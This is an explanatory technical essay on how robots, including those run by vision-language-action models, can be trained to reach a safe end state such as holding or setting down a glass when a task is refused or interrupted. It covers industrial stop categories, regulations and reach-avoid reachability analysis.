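# Training robots to reach a safe state before they stop

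## Why stopping a robot partway through a task can cause harm

A robot disengages when it stops acting on its task before finishing it. This may happen because a part has failed, a person has pressed a stop button, or the control software has rejected the instruction as unsafe. The robot is often in the middle of a movement at that point, and may still be carrying an object or leaning on something. Stopping safely can therefore require a further action, such as putting the object down or drawing the arm back. The action is meant to bring the robot to a safe end state, a condition in which it can remain after disengaging without causing harm.

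A robot in motion can cause harm by refusing to act. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car approaching an obstacle at high speed, where an AI agent that refuses to steer can cause the accident. Delay can also cause physical harm. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) points out that a slow robot may spill hot coffee in someone's lap, whereas a slow chatbot annoys its user. Most people know refusal from chatbots, where declining to explain how to build a bomb leaves the world as it was. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers still train and test the safety of language models almost entirely in chat and virtual environments.

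At present, models that refuse a hazardous task mostly do so before the robot moves, when refusing does no harm. Sun, Leet and their co-authors gave seven frontier language models five hazardous tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73% of the requests that came as text, but only 18 to 25% once they controlled a simulated two-armed robot. Six of the models then ran 864 trials on the physical robot and made 214 safety refusals. Only 12 of these came mid-task, typically when a wrist camera gave a close view of the object. In 11 of the 12, the warning sign was already legible in the first camera frame. Mid-task refusals are therefore rare largely because the models check for harm at the start and rarely check again. A model that kept checking would presumably refuse mid-task more often. A fault or an emergency stop can also interrupt a task at any moment.

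### A full glass past the edge of a shelf

Suppose someone tells a robot arm to take a full glass of water from a shelf and pour it over a box on the counter. The arm lifts the glass and carries it past the shelf's edge. Its wrist camera then shows that the box is a live power strip, and a safety check judges the instruction unsafe while the glass is still above a one-metre drop.

The crudest way to stop a robot is to freeze it, so that the software sends no further commands. Most learned robot controllers command positions (Zhang and Deng, 2026, *Neuro Inspired Robotics*), and a lower layer of motor controllers, the servos, turns each position into force. After a freeze, the servos keep holding the last position they received. If the robot is carrying a glass of water, the arm halts abruptly, some water spills, and the glass stays in the air. If the glass is pressing against the edge of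 a shelf, the servos keep pushing until something gives way or a limit trips, and they push harder the farther the arm is from the commanded position.

Cutting the power also removes the force that holds the arm up. If the arm has brakes that close when the current fails, it stays roughly where it is. Otherwise it sags, along with the glass it is holding. Some grippers keep their grip without power, while others let go. A humanoid carrying the glass could fall over, because it needs its motors to stay upright.

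If a robot carrying a glass stops by opening its gripper, the glass falls to the floor. No engineer would choose this response, but a learned controller can still produce it. In simulations reported in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), some controllers that no longer completed a forbidden task dropped the wine bottle they were holding. A test that checked only whether the task was completed would have passed them.

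Holding looks like freezing, but the controller is still running. It keeps commanding zero movement and a closed gripper, and it can respond if someone bumps the arm. The water stays in the glass. However, a hold does not end on its own. The grip may slip after ten minutes, and eventually a person has to come and take the glass. Holding is also the wrong response if the refusal comes two seconds later, when the glass is already tilted, because the arm then keeps it tilted while the water pours out.

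Setting the glass down means moving back over the shelf, lowering the glass until its base touches, opening the gripper and withdrawing. Afterwards a person can switch the robot off and leave the room. But this is the hardest way to stop, because it requires several more seconds of movement after the decision to stop, a clear patch of shelf, and a controller that can carry a full glass backwards. If a child has reached into that patch of shelf, it is better to hold the glass in place. The right response depends on where the arm, the glass and everyone nearby are, so an engineer cannot rely on wiring one response to the stop button.

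### How a robot learns what to do next

In robot learning, the state is everything about the robot and its surroundings that affects what happens next. Here it includes the angles and speeds of the joints, the tilt of the glass, how full it is, and where the shelf ends. The robot has only partial information about the state from observations, such as camera images and joint readings, which may not show that the glass is wet and slippery. An action is the command for the next instant. In the model that Liu, Wang and their co-authors trained, an action is seven numbers, six for moving the arm and one for opening or closing the gripper.

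A policy is a rule that maps observations to actions, and it is now usually a neural network. The task policy controls the robot while it does its assigned job, here carrying and pouring. A fallback policy takes control once the task policy should no longer act, and engineers call this transfer a takeover. The fallback policy can be a three-line script that holds the arm still or a trained network.

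Imitation learning is one of the two main ways to train a policy. A person steers the robot through the task by remote control while software records the observations and commands, and each recording is called a demonstration. Training then adjusts the network to assign high probability to the commands the person gave. In the notation of *RL$^2$-VLA* (2026), training maximises the average of log π(a | o, ℓ), where π is the network, o the observation, ℓ the language instruction and a the recorded actions. According to *LeRobot* (Cadene, Alibert and colleagues, 2026), imitation learning is attractive because nobody has to define success as a number and the robot runs less risk from exploring. Its weakness for stopping is that people record the task being completed, such as a glass arriving where it should. If nobody recorded an arm backing up with a full glass and returning it to the shelf,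 the network has no example of this to copy.

Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. After each action the robot receives a number, the reward, and training favours actions that lead to a large total. The total is usually r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where the discount γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. For the glass, an engineer could set the reward to 1 when the glass stands upright on the shelf with the gripper clear, and to 0 at all other times. The attempt would end at that moment or as soon as the glass falls. The robot would break many glasses while learning from this reward, which is a good reason to train it in simulation.

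Work on safe stopping uses two further quantities throughout. The value function V(s) is the total reward expected from state s if the robot follows a particular policy from there on. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the expected total if the robot first takes action a and then follows the policy. In an invented example, a fallback policy gets the glass back onto the shelf nine times in ten from where it now hangs, and its first move is to draw the arm inward. With γ set to 1, V(s) is 0.9, and so is Q for drawing the arm inward. Q for carrying the glass outward one more step might be 0.8, since the way back is then longer. Q for opening the gripper is 0.

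With this reward, V(s) is the robot's stoppability, which is the probability that the fallback policy reaches the safe end state from the present state without a failure on the way. Stoppability depends on both the state and the fallback policy, so a better fallback policy can raise the chance of saving the same hanging glass.

Many current robots run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA, which turns camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. *RL Token* (2026) describes how a VLA is typically built. A vision-language model, a network that can answer questions about pictures, encodes the images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings, and a second network called the action expert uses that encoding to generate the movement. Networks this large are slow. A robot that runs at 50 commands per second needs a new command every 20 milliseconds, but Black and his co-authors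 cite a version of the model OpenVLA that took at least 321 milliseconds per prediction even after it had been optimised for speed.

VLAs get around this by predicting a chunk, a short sequence of actions, from a single observation. The robot carries out the first part of the chunk, often about half, before taking a new observation and predicting again. Chunks span roughly half a second to two seconds, according to Zhang and Deng, and the policy receives no new observations during the part that the robot executes. In the glass example, if the safety check fires just after a chunk has begun and nothing interrupts the chunk, the arm keeps moving outward. At 25 centimetres per second, it moves about another 12 centimetres away from the shelf in half a second.

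Shorter chunks of actions help, up to a point. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) lengthened the chunks of several policies from 4 actions to 32 in simulation, and the policies became steadily worse at rescuing a task that had gone wrong. But with short chunks, consecutive predictions may follow different plans for the task, making the arm jerk from one to the other, which could spill a full glass.

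### Three things that "recovery" can mean

Much of the research relevant to safe stopping is called "recovery" research, a term that covers three different aims. They are easy to confuse because all three involve a robot getting out of a bad situation.

Most often, the aim of recovery is to continue the task. If the glass slips a little in the gripper, the robot takes a better grip and goes on to pour. The LIBERO-RECOVER benchmark tests this skill in 2,178 simulated scenarios that start from real mistakes by six robot models. A recovery counts as successful only if the robot completes the original task. All the models tested lost more than half their usual performance. A robot that put the glass back on the shelf and stopped would score zero, the same as one that dropped it.

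Other systems also build the aim of finishing the task into their control loop. In *FailSafe* (2025), a second model takes over the arm every ten steps, checks for a failure, corrects any it finds, and returns control to the task policy. In *CarryOn* (2026), a successful recovery only lets the task continue. When a recovery attempt fails, the software tries to move the arm back to an earlier pose, which is close to what a stopping robot needs, but it requests that the task resume even if that retreat fails. *Recova* (2026) trains skills that are closer to what a stopping robot needs, since its corrections can include undoing an earlier action or moving an object out of the way, but these corrections also serve to finish the task.

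A second line of research uses recovery to avoid failures. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train a task policy alongside a recovery policy that only moves the robot away from states where a failure is likely. A learned Q-function estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes. When the estimate exceeds a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead, and the task policy resumes once the danger has passed. They tested the method in six simulated settings and on one physical robot that had to avoid obstacles. Pandya and colleagues use "recovery" in much the same way for language-model agents, with experiments in simulated driving and online commerce. In the glass example, such a policy would keep the glass away from the shelf edge but then let the arm pour water over the power strip, unless the engineer had listed that as a failure too. Even then,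 the arm can avoid dropping the glass without ever putting it down, for as long as its motors last.

The third aim, recovering in order to stop, is the one that matters when a robot has to reach a safe state before it disengages. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) pursue it with a fallback policy that brings a humanoid to a stable standing posture. They note that research on balance has long covered pushes, stumbles and corrective steps, but does not map the states from which a given emergency routine can still reach such a posture. Liu, Wang and their co-authors pursue the same aim for robot arms by training a VLA to hold still, and leave setting an object down or withdrawing from contact to future work.

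Engineers built most of the available methods to return a robot to its task or keep it out of danger. Many parts of these methods can also help train a robot to reach a safe state before it stops, including the failure detectors, the risk estimates and the techniques for training a second policy. The training goal has to change, however, because neither of the original aims requires a policy to learn how to set down a glass.

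### The order of the work

Developers first have to specify the safe end state and list what counts as a failure on the way there. For the glass, the end state might be that it is upright on a surface, with the gripper open and the arm clear. They then have to find the states from which the robot can still reach that end state. For simple systems, an engineer can calculate these from the equations of motion, but a robot that works from camera images has to learn them from experience. Finally, developers can use reinforcement learning to train a fallback policy that moves away from danger or one that undoes what the robot has done, or use fine-tuning to teach a VLA to hold, retreat or put things down.

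Once the robot has a fallback policy, a monitor can predict from moment to moment whether a stop would succeed. This prediction is useful even before anyone asks for a stop, because a stop that begins while the glass is still above the shelf may work when one that begins a second later would fail. Next, the engineer has to connect the policy to the language model so that a refusal triggers the fallback instead of leaving the arm without commands. The engineer can also train a guardrail that chooses a safe action as well as blocking an unsafe one. Finally, the engineer tests the system by interrupting the robot at many points in the task and checking both whether the pouring stopped and what happened to the glass.

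## Specifying the safe end state

Before training, the developer defines two sets of states. The target set T contains the states in which the robot may end its stop. The failure set F contains the states it must not enter on the way. A stop succeeds if the robot reaches T within a time limit without entering F. Sun and colleagues use this split for their humanoid and count falls, forbidden collisions and joints pushed past their limits as failures. The developer uses both sets to compute the fallback policy's reward and to label which stops succeed when training a monitor, so the robot will learn any mistake in them.

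A computer has to be able to check both sets, which is harder than it sounds even for a simple event like a drop. Liu and colleagues, who taught a simulated arm to hold still, count an object as dropped if, for two recorded steps in a row, it is more than 10 centimetres below its height at takeover and touches neither the gripper nor the place where the forbidden task would put it. This definition works for a policy that only holds, but it would fail for one that sets things down, because it would also count a bottle that the arm lowers gently onto a table 30 centimetres below and releases. Landing speed is a better test there, because an object that falls 10 centimetres lands at about 1.4 metres per second, whereas an arm can lower it at a few centimetres per second.

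The safe end state also has to last. A glass that the arm leaves half over the edge of a shelf may stand upright for an instant before it topples. The developer can rule out such cases by requiring the target conditions to hold for, say, two seconds, and to continue to hold after the motors switch off.

### Candidates for the end state

Six end states cover most robots, and each is safe only under certain conditions.

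| End state | Safe when | Unsafe example | Safe if power fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold still | The grip is secure and a person will come | The arm is pinning someone against a post | Only if the arm has brakes and the gripper locks |
| Set down | A clear, level surface is within reach | The only free surface is a hot stove | Yes, once the arm has withdrawn and can rest or brake |
| Release contact and retract | Whatever the robot lets go of can support itself | The robot is holding up one end of a cabinet | Yes, if the arm has brakes |
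| Return home (a fixed resting pose) | The path is clear and the gripper is empty | The arm swings a hot pan past someone's face | Only if the arm can rest or brake there |
| Stand or sit | The ground or seat can bear the robot's weight | The robot is halfway up a staircase | Sitting usually, standing rarely |
| Power off | Brakes or a resting pose support every part | A humanoid is carrying a box | Already without power |

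Holding still is the wrong response when the robot has trapped someone, though it seems the most cautious of these. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes an accident in which a robot pinned a worker between the back of its arm and a post. The worker would stay pinned whether the arm held still or cut its power and closed its brakes. Schneider Electric therefore tells users of its robots to provide a way for one person to release the brakes and move the robot by hand, and warns that the arm may sag when the brakes open. A short retreat would free the worker sooner, if the robot can tell which direction leads away from the worker's body.

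Specifying only that the arm should return home doesn't determine what happens to the object it is holding, so an engineer who wants the gripper empty has to include that in the target. For comparison with their own method, Liu and colleagues trained a policy to return the arm home after takeover. It still completed 11.6% of the forbidden tasks, and 4.1% of runs included a physical incident such as a drop. In the two groups of tasks where they tracked the held object, the gripper was still touching it at the end of 98.8% of runs. The arm had usually carried the object with it and was still holding it in a new place.

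### Stop categories and the loss of power

Industrial safety engineers classify stops by what happens to the power. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* lists the three categories of the international standard IEC 60204-1:

- **Category 0:** the robot loses power immediately.
- **Category 1:** the robot comes to a controlled stop and then loses power.
- **Category 2:** the robot comes to a controlled stop and keeps its power.

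OSHA describes a common form of category 2, the safety-rated monitored stop. The motors stay powered while sensors monitor the area around the robot, and any movement there triggers an immediate stop. The robot may resume work automatically once everyone has left. This suits a pause in production, but a robot that has refused a task should not restart just because the person beside it has walked away.

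An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment, according to the standard's text as reproduced in a manual from the motor maker JVL. Both categories end with the power off, so a hold that relies on powered motors cannot be the end state of an emergency stop. It can be the end state when software refuses an instruction and the power stays on. Category 1 allows a controlled movement before the power is cut, and an arm that sets a glass down, withdraws and then loses power follows that pattern.

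The power can fail during a hold even when nobody presses the emergency stop. Whether the object then falls depends largely on the gripper. ABB specifies in a robot manual that grippers must retain the workpiece if the power fails or the controller is disturbed. But the gripper maker Schunk warns in an *Assembly and Operating Manual* that gripping force decreases when the energy supply fails, so the gripper may no longer hold the workpiece safely. The same hold could therefore belong in the target set for one gripper and outside it for the other, although the two would look identical in a simulator that never cuts the power. A developer can detect the difference by modelling the brakes and gripper as they really behave, setting all motor forces to zero once the simulated robot reaches its end state, and checking whether anything falls.

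Sun and colleagues chose a standing posture with both feet on the ground and the arms raised alongside the body. A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, so this posture can only be a temporary end state. For a longer stop, the robot would have to go on to sit, kneel or lie down. Their definition also does not cover a robot that is holding a load.

### What the rules require about held loads

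The clearest public requirement is in the European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023, available on EUR-Lex. It requires that nothing the machine is holding fall or be ejected, even if the power supply or network connection fails. If a part drifts after stopping, the movement must not present a risk. This rule covers an arm that slowly sags with a glass in its gripper. The manufacturer must design the machine to cut power to its motors after a normal stop. If operation requires the power to stay on, the machine must monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

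The regulation could also permit a fallback policy that moves the robot. An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and it may trigger safeguard movements where necessary. Setting down a load could plausibly count as one. Two other provisions limit a learned fallback. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping once someone has given the command, so the task policy must not be able to cancel the fallback. Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, so the developer should include the set-down area and the path to it in that space.

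The current international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers its integration into a working installation. The third edition of Part 1 (ISO, 2025) replaced the 2011 edition in February 2025. Its public preview lists clauses on position holding, power loss, payload settings, the different kinds of stop and moving the robot without drive power, but the requirements themselves are only in the paid version. Since the integrator usually chooses the gripper and the load, much of the responsibility for a held object presumably falls under Part 2. Both parts apply to workplaces that exclude the public, so neither was written for home robots, such as one that pours water in a kitchen.

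Balancing robots do not yet have their own standard. According to ISO's proposal for one, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of mobility, the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the standard for service robots does not cover industrial sites. The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation, an early stage at which the requirements can still change. The German standards body DIN began a project for a European version in January 2026, according to its *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. The ISO draft's published scope excludes homes and inherently dangerous loads, such as molten metal and acids, but ISO has not published what the draft requires of a humanoid that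 loses power while carrying an ordinary box.

### The minimal risk condition in cars

Makers of self-driving cars, who faced the same question earlier, call the safe end state the minimal risk condition. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) explains it as where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, "when a given trip cannot or should not be continued". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a page on draft United Nations guidance, describes it as a full stop with the parking brake on and possibly the hazard lights flashing. A parking brake holds without the engine, so the vehicle stays stopped even if it loses power.

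Where a car should stop depends on why it has to stop. BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may steer to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser sensor) might do best to stop where it is, because driving to a better place would mean driving without that sensor.

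The safe end state for a robot arm also depends on why the arm is stopping. If the software refuses an instruction, the cameras and motors still work, so the arm can carry the object to a shelf. If the wrist camera has failed, the software can no longer check whether the shelf is clear, so holding still is probably safer. A specification can therefore list several end states in order of preference, along with the faults under which the arm can still reach each one.

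### Removing the forbidden goal

One of the forbidden tasks that Liu and colleagues tested was to place a wine bottle on a rack. A fallback policy trained to set objects down on the nearest stable surface could choose the rack, and the robot would then complete the task it had just refused. If R is the set of all acceptable resting states and G is the set of states in which the forbidden task is complete, the target has to be R with every state in G removed:

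T = R \ G

G also belongs in the failure set F, because a robot can complete a forbidden task and then undo it before coming to rest, such as by turning a stove on and off again. Liu and colleagues guard against this by counting the forbidden task as complete if its condition holds at any recorded step. They treat the stove as on once its knob reaches 0.5. On a real gas stove, gas might already flow at 0.4, so a developer should set the boundary of G where the harm begins, which may be well before the task counts as finished.

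Removing G can leave T empty. If the instruction is to put a bottle on the only table in reach, the robot has nowhere else to set it down and must keep holding it or hand it to someone. The developer should check for this before training, much as Liu and colleagues first ran a scripted hold to check that holding was adequate for each task.

A robot that takes instructions in ordinary language may not know what is forbidden until it refuses, so a sensible default is to return the object to where the robot picked it up. The forbidden task was normally incomplete while the object was there, so this place is unlikely to be in G. It may still be unsuitable if someone has since put something else there.

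### A specification for the glass

For the glass of water, suppose the arm is bolted down, and its brakes close and its gripper locks when the power fails. The specification might then read as follows, with invented numbers that a developer would replace with measurements.

| Part | Condition |
|---|---|
| Target | The glass stands upright on the shelf, at least 5 cm from the edge. The gripper is open and 10 cm clear of it, and the arm is still. All this holds for 2 seconds, and the motors then switch off. |
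| If someone is reaching into the shelf | The arm holds the glass upright where it is and sounds an alarm. It sets the glass down when the shelf is clear, or a person takes it. |
| If the camera fails | The arm holds the glass as above until a person takes it. |
| If the power fails | The brakes and the gripper lock, and the glass stays where it is until a person takes it. |
| Forbidden goal | Water lands on the power strip more than half a second after takeover, or the glass stands within 50 cm of the strip. |
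| Other failures | The glass leaves the gripper without support or lands faster than 5 cm per second. The arm or the glass hits a person. A joint exceeds its limit. |
| Time limit | 10 seconds to set the glass down, not counting time spent waiting for the shelf to clear. |

Water on the floor is deliberately not counted as a failure. A glass 7 centimetres wide, filled to 1 centimetre below the rim, starts to spill at a tilt of about 16 degrees. If any spill counted as a failure, a stop that began with the glass tilted further than that would fail before the fallback policy could act. Every response would earn a reward of zero, so the reward would not train the policy to turn the glass upright. A small penalty for each spilled millilitre avoids this, and the half-second allowance for the power strip serves the same purpose when the refusal comes after pouring has begun.

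## Working out from which states a safe stop is still possible

The specification for the glass defines where a stop may end, but not when it is too late to begin one. To work that out, the developer has to find the states that leave the robot enough room and time to reach the target set T without entering the failure set F. School physics is enough to find these states when an arm carries a glass straight towards the edge of a shelf.

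### Braking before the edge

Suppose that going past the edge counts as a failure. The hand is d metres from the edge, moves towards it at v metres per second, and can slow down at b metres per second squared at most. Braking to a halt takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the hand travels v²/(2b) before it stops. It can stop in time only if

d ≥ v²/(2b)

At 1 m/s, with a braking limit of 2 m/s², the hand needs 0.25 m to stop. If the software takes 0.1 seconds to react, the hand travels 0.1 m before it starts braking, so it needs 0.35 m in total.

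The water can make this distance much longer. Its surface tilts while the hand brakes, and a glass 7 centimetres wide and full to about 2 millimetres below the rim spills at roughly 0.5 m/s², even without sloshing. If a spill counts as a failure, the hand needs 1 m to brake and 0.1 m for the delay, a total of 1.1 m, which is more room than many shelves have. Carrying the glass at 0.3 m/s would cut the distance to 0.12 m, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The task policy's speed therefore strongly affects whether a later stop can succeed.

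If the hand is 0.2 m from the edge and moving at 1 m/s, with the 2 m/s² limit and no delay, nothing has gone wrong yet, but the glass will pass the edge whatever the arm does. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a similar case with an open bag of sweets. Once a robot has yanked the bottom of the bag up too fast, the sweets will spill even if it then slows down or turns the bag.

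### Four sets of states

Viability theory is the study of how a system can stay within given limits. Aubin and Cellina (1982), in *Differential Inclusions and Viability Theory*, set out an early version, and Aubin (1991), in *Viability Theory*, gave it a book-length treatment. Let K be the set of all states outside F. The **viability kernel** of K contains the states from which at least one course of action avoids failure for ever:

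Viab(K) = { s₀ : some actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … keep sₜ in K for every t ≥ 0 }

For a hand moving towards the edge, these are the states with d ≥ v²/(2b). An engineer can also find the kernel by elimination, using a recursion that appears in *Underapproximation of Reach-Avoid Sets for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems via Lagrangian Methods* (2017). The engineer starts with K, removes every state from which no action leads to a state still in the set, and repeats this until no more states can be removed.

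A **controlled invariant set** is any set that the robot is able to stay inside. If f(s, a) is the state that follows when the robot takes action a in state s, the condition on such a set C is:

for every s in C, some action a puts f(s, a) in C

The viability kernel is the largest controlled invariant set within K, as *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) notes. Smaller controlled invariant sets also keep the robot safe and are often easier to find. For example, an engineer who counts on only 1 m/s² of braking can use the set d ≥ v²/2. Every state in this set is safe, though it leaves out some states from which the hand could stop.

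The **backward reachable set** starts from the failures and works back to the states that lead to them. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, define it for a robot and an adversary. The adversary stands for every disturbance that the robot does not control, such as a bump or a gust of wind. For a time horizon H, the set is roughly:

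B(F, H) = { s₀ : whatever the robot does, some disturbance brings sₜ into F at some t ≤ H }

If the horizon is long enough and the engineer allows for the same disturbances in both calculations, this set contains exactly the states outside the viability kernel.

Authors use the term "backward reachable set" in conflicting ways. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, point out that the engineer may want the robot to reach the target set, in which case the backward reachable set contains the good states. They also reserve "set" for arriving at exactly time H and use "tube" for arriving at any time up to H. Safety calculations nearly always need the tube, because a check made only at two seconds would miss a glass that hits a child's hand after one second and has moved past it after two. What Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin call a set is a tube in this sense.

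The **reach-avoid set** contains the states from which the robot can reach a target without failing on the way:

RA(T, F, H) = { s₀ : some actions bring sₜ into T at some t ≤ H, with sₖ outside F for all k ≤ t }

*Hamilton-Jacobi formulation for reach-avoid differential games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) shows how to compute the set of states from which a system can reach a target while avoiding failure, even against an adversary. *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints* (Fisac, Chen and colleagues, 2014) extends the method to targets and failure sets that change over time, without significantly more computation.

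A robot that must reach a safe state before it stops needs the reach-avoid set, which contains the states from which it can reach a target while avoiding failure. The definition ignores what happens after the robot reaches the target, so the target has to be a set of states where the robot can remain safely. If the target is controlled invariant, meaning the robot can stay inside it indefinitely, the whole reach-avoid set is controlled invariant too, according to Choi, Strong and colleagues (2025) in *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data*.

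### When there is time to hold but not to set down

Suppose the glass now hangs just outside the shelf, where the arm can hold it safely, and putting it down takes 3.5 seconds. Someone is walking up and will reach into the shelf in 3 seconds. Once they do, F includes every state in which the glass or the gripper is inside the shelf. The put-down would finish half a second too late, so the present state is outside the reach-avoid set for setting down. It is still in the viability kernel, because the arm can hold the glass where it is. If the refusal had come a second earlier, the arm would have had time to set the glass down.

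Starting the put-down anyway could make holding impossible as well. If the arm takes as long to withdraw as it took to move in, it has to turn back within 1.5 seconds, because after that it can neither finish the put-down nor get out of the shelf in time. *Steering with Contingencies* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by defining sets of states from which a required number of alternative targets all remain reachable.

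Whether a safe stop is possible also depends on the time horizon. If the person's hand stays in the shelf for 4 seconds, the arm can begin at 7 seconds and finish at 10.5. The present state is then in the reach-avoid set for a horizon of 11 seconds but not for one of 10. The specification for the glass avoids this problem by not counting the time the arm spends waiting for the shelf to clear.

An engineer can also treat setting an object down and holding it as a single task. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows how to compute the states from which a system can either reach a target safely or avoid failure throughout. These can include states from which the system can guarantee neither outcome on its own. Suppose someone may block the shelf, or the grip may slowly begin to slip, but never both.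 The arm cannot guarantee that it will be able to set the object down, or that it will be able to keep holding it, but it can guarantee one of the two by waiting to see which problem occurs.

### From a set to a safety value

Membership of a set is a yes-or-no matter, but an engineer also wants to know how near the robot is to losing its last safe option. Reachability methods therefore compute a number for each state. Let ℓ(s) be the margin to failure in state s, positive outside F and negative inside it. For the hand, the margin is simply d. The safety value V is the largest worst-case margin that the robot can achieve:

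V(s) = max over actions of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ]

Unlike the value function for rewards, which adds up rewards over time, this V depends only on the closest approach to failure. Full braking keeps the hand as far from the edge as possible, so for a hand moving towards the edge, V = d − v²/(2b), where d is its distance from the edge, v is its speed and b is its braking limit. At 1 m/s with a braking limit of 2 m/s², V is 0.05 m when the hand is 0.30 m from the edge. At 0.20 m, V is −0.05 m, so the hand will overrun the edge by at least 5 centimetres. The states where V is zero or more form the viability kernel.

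To compute V in harder cases, engineers split the future into the present moment and everything after it. The worst margin over the whole future is either the margin now or the worst margin from the next step on, whichever is smaller. The robot cannot change the margin now, so it should pick the action that leads to the next state with the highest value. This gives the safety Bellman equation, which Nakamura and colleagues write as:

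V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

For example, if the hand at 0.30 m brakes fully for 0.1 seconds, it is then 0.21 m from the edge and moving at 0.8 m/s, which gives V = 0.21 − 0.16 = 0.05. If it doesn't brake, it is then 0.20 m away and still moving at 1 m/s, which gives −0.05. The better action's value of 0.05 is smaller than the present margin of 0.30, so V is 0.05, as before. The calculation also shows that the robot should brake. Nakamura and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the task policy runs until V is about to turn negative, and the robot then switches to the action with the highest value.

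To solve the equation, the engineer sets V equal to ℓ everywhere and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. Each pass looks one step further ahead. For the hand at 0.20 m and 1 m/s, with steps of 0.1 seconds, the passes give:

| Time looked ahead (s) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value (m) | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.04 | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

An engineer who stopped after 0.2 seconds would wrongly accept this state as safe. The starting point also matters because the equation has false solutions. For example, setting V to −10 m everywhere satisfies it if no margin is below −10 m. The update is not a contraction, as *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains, so methods that learn V from experience usually solve a discounted version of the equation instead.

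For a robot that has to reach a target, the engineer adds a second margin g(s), which is positive inside T. A path's score is the smaller of two numbers: g at the moment the robot ends its stop, and the lowest ℓ up to that moment. The reach-avoid value W is the best score the robot can achieve:

W(s) = max over actions and t of min{ g(sₜ), lowest ℓ(sₖ) for k ≤ t }

The same split between now and later gives its Bellman equation:

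W(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max{ g(s), max over a of W(f(s, a)) } }

The robot can end its stop now and score g(s), or carry on and score the value of the next state. Either way, its score cannot exceed the current margin to failure. W is positive in the states from which the robot can get inside the target safely. Some authors, including Fisac and colleagues, reverse the signs, so a negative value means success.

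If the engineer ends the computation of V early, the result would still include some states from which failure is unavoidable, because the computation starts with every state that has not failed and removes states. The computation of W starts from the target and adds states, so ending it early would only leave out some states from which a stop is possible.

To allow for disturbances, the engineer assumes that the worst possible disturbance w follows each action and replaces V(f(s, a)) with the minimum over w of V(f(s, a, w)). If the braking may be up to a fifth weaker than 2 m/s², the worst case is 1.6 m/s², and the hand needs 0.31 m instead of 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s.

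When time runs continuously, the equation for V becomes a partial differential equation of the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs type, from which this kind of reachability analysis takes its name:

∂V/∂t + min{ 0, max over a of min over w of ∇V · f(s, a, w) } = 0

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V · f is the rate at which V changes as a result. The engineer sets V equal to ℓ at the end of the horizon and solves backwards in time. When the hand is braking fully, ∇V · f is zero because its margin stays constant.

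Taking the minimum with zero prevents a later safe state from cancelling an earlier failure. Mitchell and colleagues explain it as letting the adversary freeze the motion. Otherwise, the robot could pass through the failure set before time ran out and count as safe. They proved that the states with V ≤ 0 are the backward reachable set.

### Why exact computation is limited to a few variables

The standard way to solve these equations is to lay a grid over the possible states, store a value at each grid point, and update all the values repeatedly. The moving hand has two state variables, distance and speed. The grid needs a point for every combination of the two, because whether 0.3 m is enough room to stop depends on the speed. With 51 settings for each variable, the grid has 51², or 2,601, points, and each additional variable multiplies that number by 51.

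Four variables need 6.8 million values. An arm with seven joints has fourteen variables, an angle and a speed for each joint, and would need about 8 × 10²³ values before adding any variables for the glass. Reducing the grid to ten points per variable would still leave 10¹⁴ values, or about 400 terabytes at four bytes each. The grid would also be too coarse to be useful, with points 38 degrees apart for a joint that turns through 340 degrees.

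Faster computers have helped less than one might expect. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could handle up to three variables interactively, and four or five slowly. In *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, Weekly and Bayen (2026) solved a problem with four variables in 16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor, using 31 points per variable. With 51 points per variable, the table was about seven times as large, and solving the problem took 0.22 seconds, nearly fourteen times as long, partly because a finer grid also requires shorter time steps. Weekly and Bayen write that computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and they recommend other methods above four.

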